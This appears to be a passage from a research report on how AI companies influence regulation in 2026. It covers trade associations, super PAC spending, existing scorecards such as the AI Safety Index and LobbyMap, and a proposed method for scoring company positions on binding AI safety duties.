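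The institute also describes Tech:NYC as co-founded by Meta. Kokalitcheva (2016) reported in *New York Tech Companies Are Getting a New Lobby Organization* that when the group started in 2016, its co-chairs were the investor Fred Wilson and AOL's chief executive, Tim Armstrong, and Facebook was one of many supporting companies. An early supporter may only have paid fees, without helping to decide the association's purpose as a founder does.

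Members differ greatly in how much control they have over an association. A large member can threaten to leave and take its fees with it, and a director can object before a letter goes out. An ordinary member may learn about the letter from the newspapers. LobbyMap, which scores companies on their climate lobbying, already gives more weight to closer ties. The following rules adapt that idea to AI bills:

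- A founding role, a major share of the funding or a seat on the executive committee is strong evidence that a member accepts the association's position. An ordinary board seat is moderate evidence, and membership alone is weak.
- A company's own letter on the same version of a bill overrides the association's.
- If a company publicly dissents, the association's position no longer counts as the company's.
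- Each association counts once per bill, however many letters it signs. CCIA signed the joint letter in May and asked for a veto in June, but this is still one position.
- The company must have held its seat or membership when the association acted.

A company's seat on a trade association's board does not by itself show that the company approved the association's statements. Tech:NYC's executive committee includes nobody from Google, Meta or Microsoft, and one director among 70 is unlikely to approve every statement. Meta's link to the AI Alliance is closer. Meta objected to SB 1047 in 2024 because of its effect on open-source providers, and the alliance's letter made much the same objection to the RAISE Act, which strengthens the link. But IBM also helped found the alliance and releases open models, so Meta may not have been the one that asked for the letter.

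Under these rules, Meta probably opposed the original RAISE Act, and Google and Microsoft possibly did. A researcher should still enter all three as "association opposed, company silent", so that readers can see the evidence and draw a different conclusion.

Members of trade associations rarely dissent in public, but some do. Apple left the US Chamber of Commerce in 2009 over the Chamber's opposition to climate regulation. Because members can object or leave, a company's silence over several years and several bills is stronger evidence that it accepts an association's position than its silence about one letter. Even so, a company may stay because it values the association's work on other issues, such as taxes or patents.

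### Leading the Future

AI companies and their executives can also try to influence who gets elected. In the 2026 midterm elections they did this mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors, but some of those donors are nonprofits that do not have to name their own.

Leading the Future, a super PAC started in August 2025, opposes regulations that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026). It wants one national framework in place of state laws. It passes most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, has used advertisements to ask Congress for a national standard.

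Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave the super PAC $25 million. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, gave a combined $50 million by Rozen's count. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts the total from the same donors higher, at $125 million.

The lower figure fits the group's accounts better. The group raised $50 million in late 2025 (San Francisco Public Press) and another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Koltai reports that it had paid out about $52 million by early November. That would leave $23 million, and it ended the campaign with just over $20 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The higher figures may include pledges or money that went to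 affiliated groups. In April the network said it had raised more than $140 million.

The network's best-known target was Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June. It also supported candidates who shared its aims, including Andy Barr, a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky who wanted federal law to block state AI rules.

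### Meta's committees

Meta funded its own super PACs instead of joining the network. It put $65 million into two of them, the American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. They mostly supported technology-friendly candidates in California and opposed what Meta considered burdensome AI legislation, according to a Politico report cited by the San Francisco Public Press.

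Meta's committees are the easiest to attribute, because the company itself funded them and they had a declared aim. They concentrate on state politics, so totals for congressional races leave out most of their work. They are also consistent with what Meta's leaders have said in public.

### Public First and Anthropic's restricted gifts

Public First Action is a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and against federal preemption of state laws. Its three linked super PACs are Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and the bipartisan Public First PAC. On 30 June it said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that and added $20 million in July, so the total must have passed $100 million.

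Anthropic (2026) announced that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". The company wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties and eventually block dangerous deployments, and it wanted tighter export controls on chips. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network's election work.

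Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him, according to Stan. Under Anthropic's restriction, none of its own money should have paid for this support. Public First Action had sent about $24 million to its three super PACs, by Koltai's figures, and had raised at least $60 million from donors other than Anthropic.

The restriction has less practical effect than it seems to, because when Anthropic pays for an organisation's research and public education, it frees other donors' money for elections. The press therefore had some reason to call Public First's Democratic arm "backed by Anthropic", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) does. The phrase does not mean that Anthropic chose or paid for the advertisements.

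### Company money and personal money

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (29 September 2026) puts the industry's donations to super PACs and nonprofits at over $180 million. The Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on money in politics, includes donations from companies, executives and investors in that total. The table lists the largest gifts separately and uses the lower figure for Leading the Future.

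| Donor | Kind of money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Company | Its own super PACs | $65 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Investment firm and personal | Leading the Future | $50 million |
| Anthropic | Company, barred from election use | Public First Action | $40 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Dario Amodei | Personal | Public First's network | $1 million |

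These gifts total $181 million, or $231 million with Koltai's figure for Leading the Future. The second total matches the Center's, but this may be a coincidence, because the Center names OpenAI and Sam Altman among the donors and neither is in the table.

AI super PACs had spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats by 5 November, according to a tracker cited by Stan. That figure covers spending, not donations, and predates the committees' post-election reports, which were due on 3 December.

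The Center's total measures how much money the industry put into politics, but it is too broad for a study of company positions because it combines donations to opposing groups. Anthropic's $40 million went to a group that supports stronger safeguards, and the $75 million from the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz went to that group's main opponent. The Center argues that companies use such money to drown out the public, which could be true of both sides.

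OpenAI has distanced itself from the gift by its president, Greg Brockman. According to Rozen, the company wrote in a blog post that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity. Brockman's spokesperson declined to comment, but Brockman wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation." The New York Times reported that the couple have since backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million, and Leading the Future would not discuss the report. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

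The distinction is fair. California law generally bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, so OpenAI could not simply have forbidden the gift. Some critics ignore this distinction. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) names OpenAI itself as a funder, though the company is not among the donors Koltai lists.

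Brockman's gift is still some evidence of OpenAI's position, because he is the company's president and signed the White House accord on its behalf. OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act after Hochul signed it, and a group Brockman had funded then spent millions to keep the bill's co-author out of Congress. If OpenAI had paid, this would be strong evidence of a gap between its public statements and its political spending. But the gift came from Brockman, so it is stronger evidence of his own position than of the company's. He may also have supported the group's general aims without choosing its targets.

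A researcher should record money from companies, executives and investors separately. For Anthropic, the records would show a large restricted gift from the company and a small gift for elections from its chief executive. Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI and in many other companies with different interests, so its donations should not be counted as OpenAI's or Brockman's.

### What election money shows

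A donation is better evidence of a donor's views than a speech, because the donor gives up money to make it. A donor is unlikely to spend $25 million on a group whose aims it opposes. But the donation usually supports a broad aim, such as "safeguards" or a "national framework", rather than a particular rule. Such a donation cannot show whether the donor would accept independent audits or a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

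Koltai analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns and found that they often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also praised candidates of both parties for reasons unrelated to AI.

These advertisements were written to win votes, so donors may have cared about AI even when the advertisements didn't mention it. A candidate's own record is better evidence of what a donor hoped for. The campaign against Bores was unusual because both his record and the advertising dealt explicitly with AI. He had written an AI law, and Think Big's first advertisement attacked him for a bill that "hands AI to state regulators", according to The American Prospect.

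Shortly before the vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in primaries, mostly where the outcome was in doubt, but that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Supporting candidates who will win anyway does little to change Congress, and is easier to explain as a way to earn goodwill.

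Election results are a poor measure of what voters thought about AI rules. Bores lost his primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Voters may have disliked data centres or preferred Democrats that year.

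The Campaign Legal Center has complained to the Federal Election Commission that two super PACs, American Mission and Think Big, hid how they spent their money by paying shell companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports the allegation that each sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations registered on the same day. If the allegation is true, the payments concealed which firms made the advertisements, but not who funded the super PACs.

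Hidden donors are a bigger problem for attributing positions to companies. Public First Action and Build American AI are nonprofits, and the public knows about Anthropic's $40 million mainly because Anthropic announced it. Public First Action's super PACs must report the money they receive from the nonprofit, but their reports do not show who gave it to the nonprofit.

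## Existing scorecards of corporate positions

Scorecards turn companies' letters, donations and statements into comparable ratings. Two projects have done this for AI developers, but neither scores lobbying separately. LobbyMap, which covers climate policy, has scored companies' lobbying since 2015.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades leading AI developers on safety twice a year. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator, "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations", covers how companies try to shape or respond to AI safety laws. The institute's staff collect public statements, testimony, consultation responses, trade association positions and work on technical standards. They give this evidence to a panel of seven outside reviewers.

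The table summarises the evidence and adds each company's grade for the domain that includes the indicator.

| Company | Main evidence on policy engagement | Domain grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported SB 53 and SB 315, gave $20 million to Public First Action | B+ |
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047, supported SB 315 and preemption, president co-founded Leading the Future | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed SB 1047, associations opposed three later state bills | B- |
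| Meta | Lobbied against SB 1047, associations opposed two later state bills | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | Helped draft China's binding standard on labelling AI-generated content | D |
| xAI | Musk supported SB 1047, otherwise no public stance | D |
| Z.ai | None listed | D |
| DeepSeek | Helped draft a voluntary Chinese security standard for generative AI | D- |
| Mistral | Chief executive called EU regulation "workable" | D- |

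Reviewers grade lobbying only as part of a wider domain, "Information Sharing and Public Messaging". Policy engagement is one of its ten indicators, which also include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models and whether it reports serious incidents. Each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much lobbying counted. If all domains and indicators had equal weight, policy engagement would make up one sixtieth of a company's overall grade.

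One of the edition's key findings is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. This is the institute's summary of the reviewers' written comments, not a measurement of the gap. For Google DeepMind, reviewers contrasted Hassabis's public messaging with the parent company's political conduct, which one called "largely uncooperative on policy". But Hassabis runs only part of Google, so he may sincerely disagree with its lobbyists. For xAI, they contrasted Musk's warnings with the company's silence on most bills, which is weaker evidence of a gap than opposition would be.

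Reviewers criticized OpenAI more specifically, citing its opposition to SB 53, its reversal on Illinois legislation within a month, and its connection to Leading the Future. However, the evidence sheet they received lists OpenAI as having "no public stance" on SB 53. The reviewers may have relied on their own knowledge, but readers can't trace the claim about SB 53 to the evidence sheet.

Meta's domain grade is much lower than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's, but Meta is missing from the finding, probably because its leaders have openly asked for less regulation.

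### Checking the Index's evidence

Several other entries do not match the primary documents. The sheet dates OpenAI's lobbying on the AI Act to 2023 and describes it as concerning models such as GPT-4. OpenAI sent its white paper in September 2022, before GPT-4 came out; 2023 is the year of the TIME article. The sheet also repeats the institute's inaccurate summary of OpenAI's letter on SB 1047.

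The only entry for Mistral is a remark by its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, that the AI Act is far from ideal but workable. The entry leaves out the company's 2023 campaign against binding duties for foundation models and Mensch's 2025 request for a two-year pause. A reader would think that Mistral had mostly accepted the Act.

The sheet treats Anthropic's preference for federal rules, which the company stated while endorsing SB 53, as a departure from its earlier support for state authority. The two positions are compatible, since Amodei had objected to blocking state laws without a federal replacement.

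The sheet's history may explain how some of these errors survived. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave links for most of its entries on lobbying. The winter edition repeated many of those entries without their links, and the latest edition restores only some of the links. Eight of the articles linked in summer 2025 have web addresses ending in a tag that ChatGPT adds, and two such links remain in the latest sheet for this indicator. The tag suggests that someone found the page through ChatGPT, perhaps using it as a search engine. It does not show that ChatGPT wrote the entry, but a chatbot can link to the right article and still summarise a letter wrongly. Anyone reusing these entries should check them against the letters.

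The institute also has its own policy aims. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, as saying AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". In an October 2025 statement, the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Endorsing that statement is another of the ten indicators in the domain. One of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

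These interests are a reason for care, but the errors do not all favour the institute's cause. The entries for Mistral and OpenAI ("no public stance") both make the company look less opposed to regulation than it was. A simpler explanation is that a small team was covering 37 indicators for nine companies. The institute also surveys the companies, but none of the survey's four sections is about lobbying, so companies have no obvious place to correct these entries.

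The evidence ends on 3 June 2026. It therefore misses OpenAI's request in August for a stricter SB 53, and the White House accord.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch alone and launched it without funding or institutional backing. Its scorecard gave companies percentages on weighted categories of safety practice, such as protecting model weights from theft. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and that he knew of no better design. Another reader asked what a score of 37% would mean but got no answer in the thread.

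The site's record of companies' policy advocacy avoided this problem because it was written in prose. It covered state bills, preemption, the AI Act and super PACs, and linked to letters and other primary sources. It gave the exact registered position where there was one, such as "oppose unless amended" for Google on SB 1047, and listed trade associations separately from the companies they represent. This makes it easier to check than the Index.

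Stein-Perlman's scorecard was more careful than the Index about some ambiguous cases. The Index describes Anthropic's final position on SB 1047 as cautious support, but Stein-Perlman recorded it as neutral. He argued that someone who thinks a bill is only slightly better than nothing may reasonably prefer to wait for a better one. Anthropic's final letter was hedged enough that either label is defensible.

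The record's main weakness is that it depends on one person's judgement. Stein-Perlman called OpenAI's letter about California's rules deceitful, a claim about intent that cannot be verified from the letter alone. He also had the impression that companies oppose regulation more in private than in public, but an impression is hard for others to test. He published no rules that someone else could use to assign the same labels.

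In September 2025 Stein-Perlman announced that he had stopped maintaining the site, though he might return to it or hand it over, so its record ends before New York and Illinois enacted their laws and before OpenAI began supporting state bills. It remains a good guide to 2024 and most of 2025.

### How LobbyMap works

LobbyMap belongs to InfluenceMap, a non-profit think tank based in London. According to InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Data*, it covers 1,000 companies and 330 industry associations. Analysts collect up to several hundred items of evidence on each from seven kinds of public source:

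- the organisation's websites
- its social media and other communications
- its answers to CDP, a non-profit that runs a climate disclosure system
- consultation responses and other direct contact with governments, including papers released under freedom-of-information laws
- reports in established media
- statements by its chief executive or chair
- financial filings and calls with investors

InfluenceMap does not include lobbying registers among its data sources, though it is considering adding them. The registers would be more useful for measuring how actively a company lobbies than for identifying which side it takes.

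The analysts sort the evidence under 13 queries. Four are general, such as whether a company accepts the need for climate regulation. Seven concern kinds of policy: carbon taxes, emissions trading, energy efficiency, renewable energy, the wider energy transition, emission standards and carbon sinks. The last two concern how openly the company reports its own lobbying and that of its associations. The analysts put each item of evidence in one cell of a grid, with queries as rows and sources as columns.

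Each item gets a score from +2 to -2 against either a specific government proposal or the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research.

| Score | Compared with a government proposal | Compared with IPCC findings |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | Strong support, or a request to make it stricter | Detailed position that agrees |
| +1 | General support | Broad agreement |
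| 0 | Unclear | Unclear |
| -1 | Unsupportive, or support with conditions that would weaken it | Appears to disagree |
| -2 | Opposition | Contradicts them |

Most evidence is now scored against IPCC findings. If a company was responding to a government proposal, its response is scored against that proposal instead, provided that the government is a party to the Paris Agreement and the proposal does not clearly conflict with IPCC findings. The proposal must also be close to the government's original intention. Otherwise, a company could lobby to weaken a proposal and then earn a high score for supporting the weakened version.

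Analysts also rate each item's importance from 0 to 10, so that a detailed submission counts for more than a passing remark. The software combines the item scores within each cell, then combines the cell scores. Consultation responses and statements by top management are the most heavily weighted sources, and specific policies count for more than general attitudes. Weights also vary by industry. For example, emission standards count for more when scoring carmakers.

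Evidence counts for up to five years, but only the last three years contribute much. If a cell is empty, the software spreads that cell's weight across the other cells in the same row. InfluenceMap says this keeps a company from losing points for staying out of policies that do not affect it.

Each company ends up with four results.

| Result | What it measures | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation score, 0–100 | The company's own lobbying | Above 75 is broad support, 50–75 is mixed, below 50 is increasingly opposed |
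| Relationship score, 0–100 | Lobbying by its industry associations | Same thresholds |
| Performance band, A+ to F | Both scores combined | A+ starts at 95, B at 75, and F is below 25 |
| Engagement intensity, 0–100 | How actively it lobbies, on either side | Above 12 is active, above 25 is highly active or strategic |

A company with an intensity below 5 gets no organisation score, because there is too little evidence to judge it.

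The relationship score measures how close the company is to each association, on a scale from 1 to 10. It is higher if the company has a board seat or the association has few members, and lower if the company publicly disagrees with the association. Analysts also rate how powerful each association is. For example, if a company belongs to two equally powerful associations, with a closeness of 8 to one that scores 30 and a closeness of 2 to one that scores 80, an average weighted by closeness would be 40. This is much nearer to the score of the first association. InfluenceMap does not publish its exact formula, so the example shows only the principle.

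### A company's profile

The profile of Unilever, the consumer goods company, is typical. The public page shows the four results and a written summary above the grid. A reader who clicks on a cell sees its evidence, with an exact quotation, the analyst's comment, a link to the source and a dated copy in case the original disappears. Another tab lists the company's associations and the strength of each tie.

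Scorecards that count a company's ties to industry associations need to correct for cases where the company disagrees with them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes a similar analysis, Social LobbyMap, of lobbying over an EU law on human rights and environmental abuses in supply chains. Associations generally opposed the law more than individual companies did and lobbied much more intensively. Unilever, Nestlé and L'Oréal publicly disagreed with some of their own associations, so a method that simply gave each company its associations' positions would have got these three wrong.

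Associations also have profiles, but no relationship score. The Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership announced that the Corporate Leaders Groups, a business network it convenes, had ranked first among 30 EU associations with a score of 92, an A.

### Uses and tests of the scores

Investors are among the main users. InfluenceMap's *Disclosure on Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* explains that its assessments of more than 150 companies feed into the benchmark of Climate Action 100+, a large investor coalition. This gives companies a reason to care about their scores. InfluenceMap reports more than 500 direct exchanges a year with over 200 companies and associations, and anyone can comment on a profile online.

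Researchers have mostly used the scores to train and test software. Morio and Manning's *An NLP Benchmark Dataset for Assessing Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* turns LobbyMap's records into a dataset of about 10,000 documents. A model has to find the pages that contain evidence, identify the query they concern and classify the company's stance. The survey *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025) reports model scores between 31% and 57.3% on this dataset, depending on how strict the measure is. Those results come from much older language models, so they are a poor guide to what current ones could do.

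*Automated Evidence Extraction and Scoring for Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (2025) describes a later system, tested on data prepared with InfluenceMap. The system retrieves relevant passages, then uses an openly available language model to propose a score and give a reason for it. The written reasons are useful because an analyst can quickly reject bad ones.

Both projects test how well software reproduces the labels of LobbyMap's analysts, and they assume those labels are correct. InfluenceMap says its system should give identical results whoever does the scoring, but its methodology includes no figures on how often two analysts agree. Birhane and colleagues published such figures for their study of regulatory capture, and agreement before discussion was low. LobbyMap's scale is simpler than their list of 27 mechanisms, so its analysts probably agree more often, but InfluenceMap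 could settle the question by publishing a test.

### Criticisms and replies

Future 500's *Demystifying InfluenceMap* makes the main business objection. The consultancy, which works with companies and campaigners, points out that some companies genuinely disagree with the IPCC's conclusions about policy. Such companies may be able to do little to improve their ratings.

InfluenceMap answers that it has no preferred climate policy and only compares companies' positions with those of outside authorities. The objection describes the scoring correctly but identifies only a minor fault, since a score that a company could raise without changing its lobbying would be worthless. The objection does show that a low score indicates disagreement with a particular standard rather than bad faith.

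Masami Hasegawa, a director at Keidanren, Japan's most powerful business federation, made a related complaint. In an October 2020 Financial Times story listed on InfluenceMap's website, Hasegawa said that decarbonisation is not the only goal that matters. This is true, and LobbyMap does not measure what a policy would do to energy prices or jobs, so its score does not cover a company's politics as a whole.

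InfluenceMap's claim to be "policy neutral" is harder to defend. The IPCC describes its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive, and InfluenceMap has to turn that work into a ranking of positions. It favors findings that fit 1.5°C of warming over those that fit 2°C. It also assumes that a qualifying government proposal is the right standard, so a company that opposes an emissions trading scheme because it prefers a carbon tax can lose points on one query and gain them on another. These are reasonable choices, and InfluenceMap publishes them.

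InfluenceMap also acknowledges that it cannot show what effect a company had on a particular decision, and that it has no information about private meetings unless a record becomes public.

### What would work for AI

LobbyMap's way of showing evidence would work for AI with almost no change. If the AI Safety Index had put an exact quotation and a copy of the letter beside each entry, a reader could have spotted the mistakes about OpenAI in minutes.

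The five-point scale would also work for named bills. With the original SB 1047 as the benchmark, OpenAI's letter would score -2 and Anthropic's first letter -1, since Anthropic offered support on conditions that would have removed the state's power to judge safety plans. The scale would distinguish the two letters without counting Anthropic's conditional offer as support.

The treatment of missing evidence needs more care. LobbyMap would rightly give xAI no score for staying silent on a bill. But it redistributes an empty cell's weight across the rest of the row, so if a developer praised licensing in speeches and never responded to a consultation on it, LobbyMap would score only the speeches.

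Averaging is a bigger problem for anyone studying the gap between statements and lobbying. Speeches by executives and submissions to governments are the two most heavily weighted sources in LobbyMap. If a company scored +2 on one and -2 on the other, with equal weights, the average would be 0, the same as for a company with no clear position. The headline score would hide the contradiction, though it would still be visible in the grid, and InfluenceMap says its system can identify such inconsistencies. An AI scorecard would have to report the two scores separately.

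A five-year average can also hide changes in an AI company's position. OpenAI asked for an exemption from state rules in August 2025 and for stricter state rules a year later. An average over both would describe it as mixed, which was not its position at either date. Large AI developers have taken positions on far fewer rules than oil companies have, so a single letter could change a score substantially.

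### The missing authority

LobbyMap's benchmark is the hardest part of it to copy. IPCC findings can serve as a benchmark because governments have already agreed on a goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Researchers model which combinations of policy and technology would meet that goal. For its 2022 report, the IPCC analysed more than 1,500 scenarios and sorted them by the warming they would cause. InfluenceMap looks for findings common to the scenarios that meet the goal.

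AI policy has no equivalent of either step. Governments have not agreed on how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, and nobody can calculate how much an annual audit would reduce it. The International AI Safety Report summarises research on risks and safeguards for governments but does not recommend policies. Even if the report had the IPCC's standing, a scorer would have no agreed target to combine with its findings.

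Scoring companies against government proposals gives conflicting results when governments disagree. In 2025 California enacted SB 53 while the White House was trying to stop states from regulating AI. A company that lobbied for federal preemption of state AI laws would score +2 measured against the federal position and -2 measured against California's. In climate policy, InfluenceMap uses the IPCC's findings instead of a government body's position when that body has rejected the Paris Agreement. It judged the US Environmental Protection Agency to have done so in 2019. AI policy has no comparable treaty for choosing between governments' positions, and no body of findings to use in their place.

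The two AI scorecards rely on judgement instead. The Future of Life Institute uses a panel, which reduces the effect of one person's mistakes, but another panel might weigh the same evidence differently. Stein-Perlman used his own views and stated them openly. He thought SB 53 and the RAISE Act were too weak to matter much, but deferred to experts who were more optimistic.

A scorer could also measure each company against its own public statements. This needs no outside authority, but it rewards companies for promising little.

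A scorecard could instead measure only how far a company supports binding rules, without claiming that stricter rules are better. People who think SB 1047 was a bad bill could then use the same score as people who wanted it signed.

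## How to build an index of company positions on binding rules

A small team could build an index that measures how much AI developers support binding rules, without judging whether the rules are wise. Two people could probably maintain it part-time if they covered about ten companies and the dozen or so bills a year that would bind developers of advanced models.

Each entry would record one company's position on one duty, as stated in one dated document. Scoring duties is less likely to mislead than scoring whole bills, because a bill can add a safety requirement while removing liability. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes SB 3444, an Illinois liability bill that OpenAI backed in April 2026. Developers would have had to publish a safety plan, and in return they would not have been liable if their model killed or seriously injured 100 or more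 people, unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI said it supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm. An index of duties would record OpenAI's position as opposition to liability, which an index of bills might miss by counting it as support for a safety bill.

### The benchmark

The benchmark consists of six duties. Each has a minimum, taken from a law, a bill or a company's own proposal.

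| Duty | Minimum | Where the minimum comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A public authority can stop a developer from releasing a model | Altman's 2023 testimony |
| Testing before release | A developer must put its model through required tests for severe risks | The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 |
| Independent audit | An outside auditor checks every year whether the developer follows its safety framework | Illinois SB 315 |
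| Incident reporting | A developer reports serious incidents to a public authority within 15 days | California SB 53 |
| Liability | Courts can make a careless developer pay for a catastrophe its model helped cause | California SB 1047 |
| International verification | A developer accepts inspection under an agreement between governments | OpenAI's 2023 post on superintelligence |

These minimums keep the team's opinions out of individual scores, but those opinions still affect which duties the index covers. It leaves out copyright, children's safety and chip exports, and a company could score quite differently on those. A high score isn't praise either, since someone who thinks licensing would entrench large developers can read a +2 on licensing as a criticism.

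Coders score what would happen to the duty if officials did exactly what the company asked.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| +2 | Supports a binding duty that meets the minimum |
| +1 | Supports a binding duty that falls short of the minimum, or supports the duty with reservations or conditions |
| 0 | Takes no clear side, or supports only a voluntary version |
| -1 | Asks to delay the duty, narrow it below the minimum or add a way round it |
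| -2 | Asks officials to reject or remove the duty |

### Which sources count most

Some documents reveal a company's direction better than others, so each score has a weight.

| Weight | Lobbying | Public statements |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Signed letters, proposed amendments and released lobbying papers | None |
| 3 | Registered positions and open support for, or opposition to, a pending bill | Testimony and detailed policy proposals |
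| 2 | Officials' minutes of what a company said | Signed essays and company posts |
| 1 | Press reports from unnamed sources, and endorsements after a legislature has passed the bill | Speeches, interviews and social media |

Letters proposing changes outrank registered positions because they show what a company wants changed. Minutes count for less because they are second-hand summaries, and late endorsements count for less because they can still influence a governor but can't change the bill's text. More detailed statements get more weight, since it is easier to hold a company to a written proposal than to a remark in an interview.

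The index gives no weight to lobbying registers, because filings like the Microsoft one that cainhillier examined don't record whether the company supports or opposes a rule. It also gives no weight to donations or signatures on voluntary accords, because neither shows that a company supports a particular duty.

The ranking of these sources is easier to defend than their exact weights. Nobody can show that a letter should count exactly four times as much as a press report, so the team should check whether its results change when all the weights are equal.

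A public endorsement of a named bill could count as either a statement or lobbying. The index counts it as lobbying because the company is asking officials to act on a particular rule. General proposals for a future law count as statements. The same document can contain both lobbying and statements.

### The formula

For each company and duty, the team calculates a weighted average of the scores:

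average = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here s is a score and w is its weight. The team does this once for public statements and once for lobbying. It then averages across duties, counting each duty equally, to get a statement score S and a lobbying score L. The gap, S minus L, can range from -4 to +4. A positive gap means the company supports binding rules more in public than in its lobbying.

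Three restrictions keep the comparison fair. A duty counts towards a company's gap only if there is evidence on it from both public statements and lobbying records, each with a total weight of at least 2. A ranking of companies uses only duties that count for all of them. All the evidence must come from the same year.

Without the last restriction, changes of position would look like gaps. Altman supported independent audits in May 2023 (+2), and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which required them, in August 2024 (-2). That would be a gap of 4, the largest possible, but OpenAI could have changed its position during those 15 months.

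### A worked example for 2026

The example covers January to November 2026. It uses a selection of each company's records, so it illustrates the method and is not a final rating.

OpenAI's main statement is *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposes a federal law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the blueprint would require a federal body, CAISI, to evaluate models before release, but developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. This falls short of the minimum for testing, so it scores +1. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the proposed duties also include independent audits and incident reporting, which score +2 each. The blueprint includes liability for severe harms without a blanket exemption, but the Institute for Security and Technology found this the hardest part to pin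 down, so it scores +1.

In September, Lehane (2026) repeated much of this in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Summarising an earlier proposal adds no new scores, but Lehane also supported federal reporting of serious incidents, with notice to organisations whose systems a model had broken into (+2), and compatible international standards (+1).

Anthropic published its own federal framework in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic wanted qualified third parties to test models and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous ones. These two positions and its support for outside audits each score +2. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) confirms that the tests would be mandatory. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was more confident about some parts of the framework than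 others, but a general caveat doesn't lower a score.

| Statement | Weight | Licensing | Testing | Audit | Incidents | Liability | International |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: federal blueprint, June | 3 | – | +1 | +2 | +2 | +1 | – |
| OpenAI: Lehane's post, September | 2 | – | – | – | +2 | – | +1 |
| Anthropic: post on self-improving AI, June | 2 | – | – | – | – | – | +1 |
| Anthropic: federal framework, June | 3 | +2 | +2 | +2 | – | – | – |
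| Anthropic: Amodei's second essay on pacing, November | 2 | – | +2 | +2 | – | +2 | – |

Much of the two companies' lobbying concerned Illinois. Munis reports that Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The index scores this opposition +2 because rejecting the bill would leave developers liable. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which included incident reporting. It also backed House Bill 4705, which had similar child-safety provisions, according to Capitol News Illinois. The index counts a bill once when both chambers consider versions of it.

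Both companies supported SB 315, which scores only +1 on testing because it requires developers to publish reports on their models but not to run tests. OpenAI's August request for a stricter SB 53 scores +2 on incident reporting. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* also reports this request.

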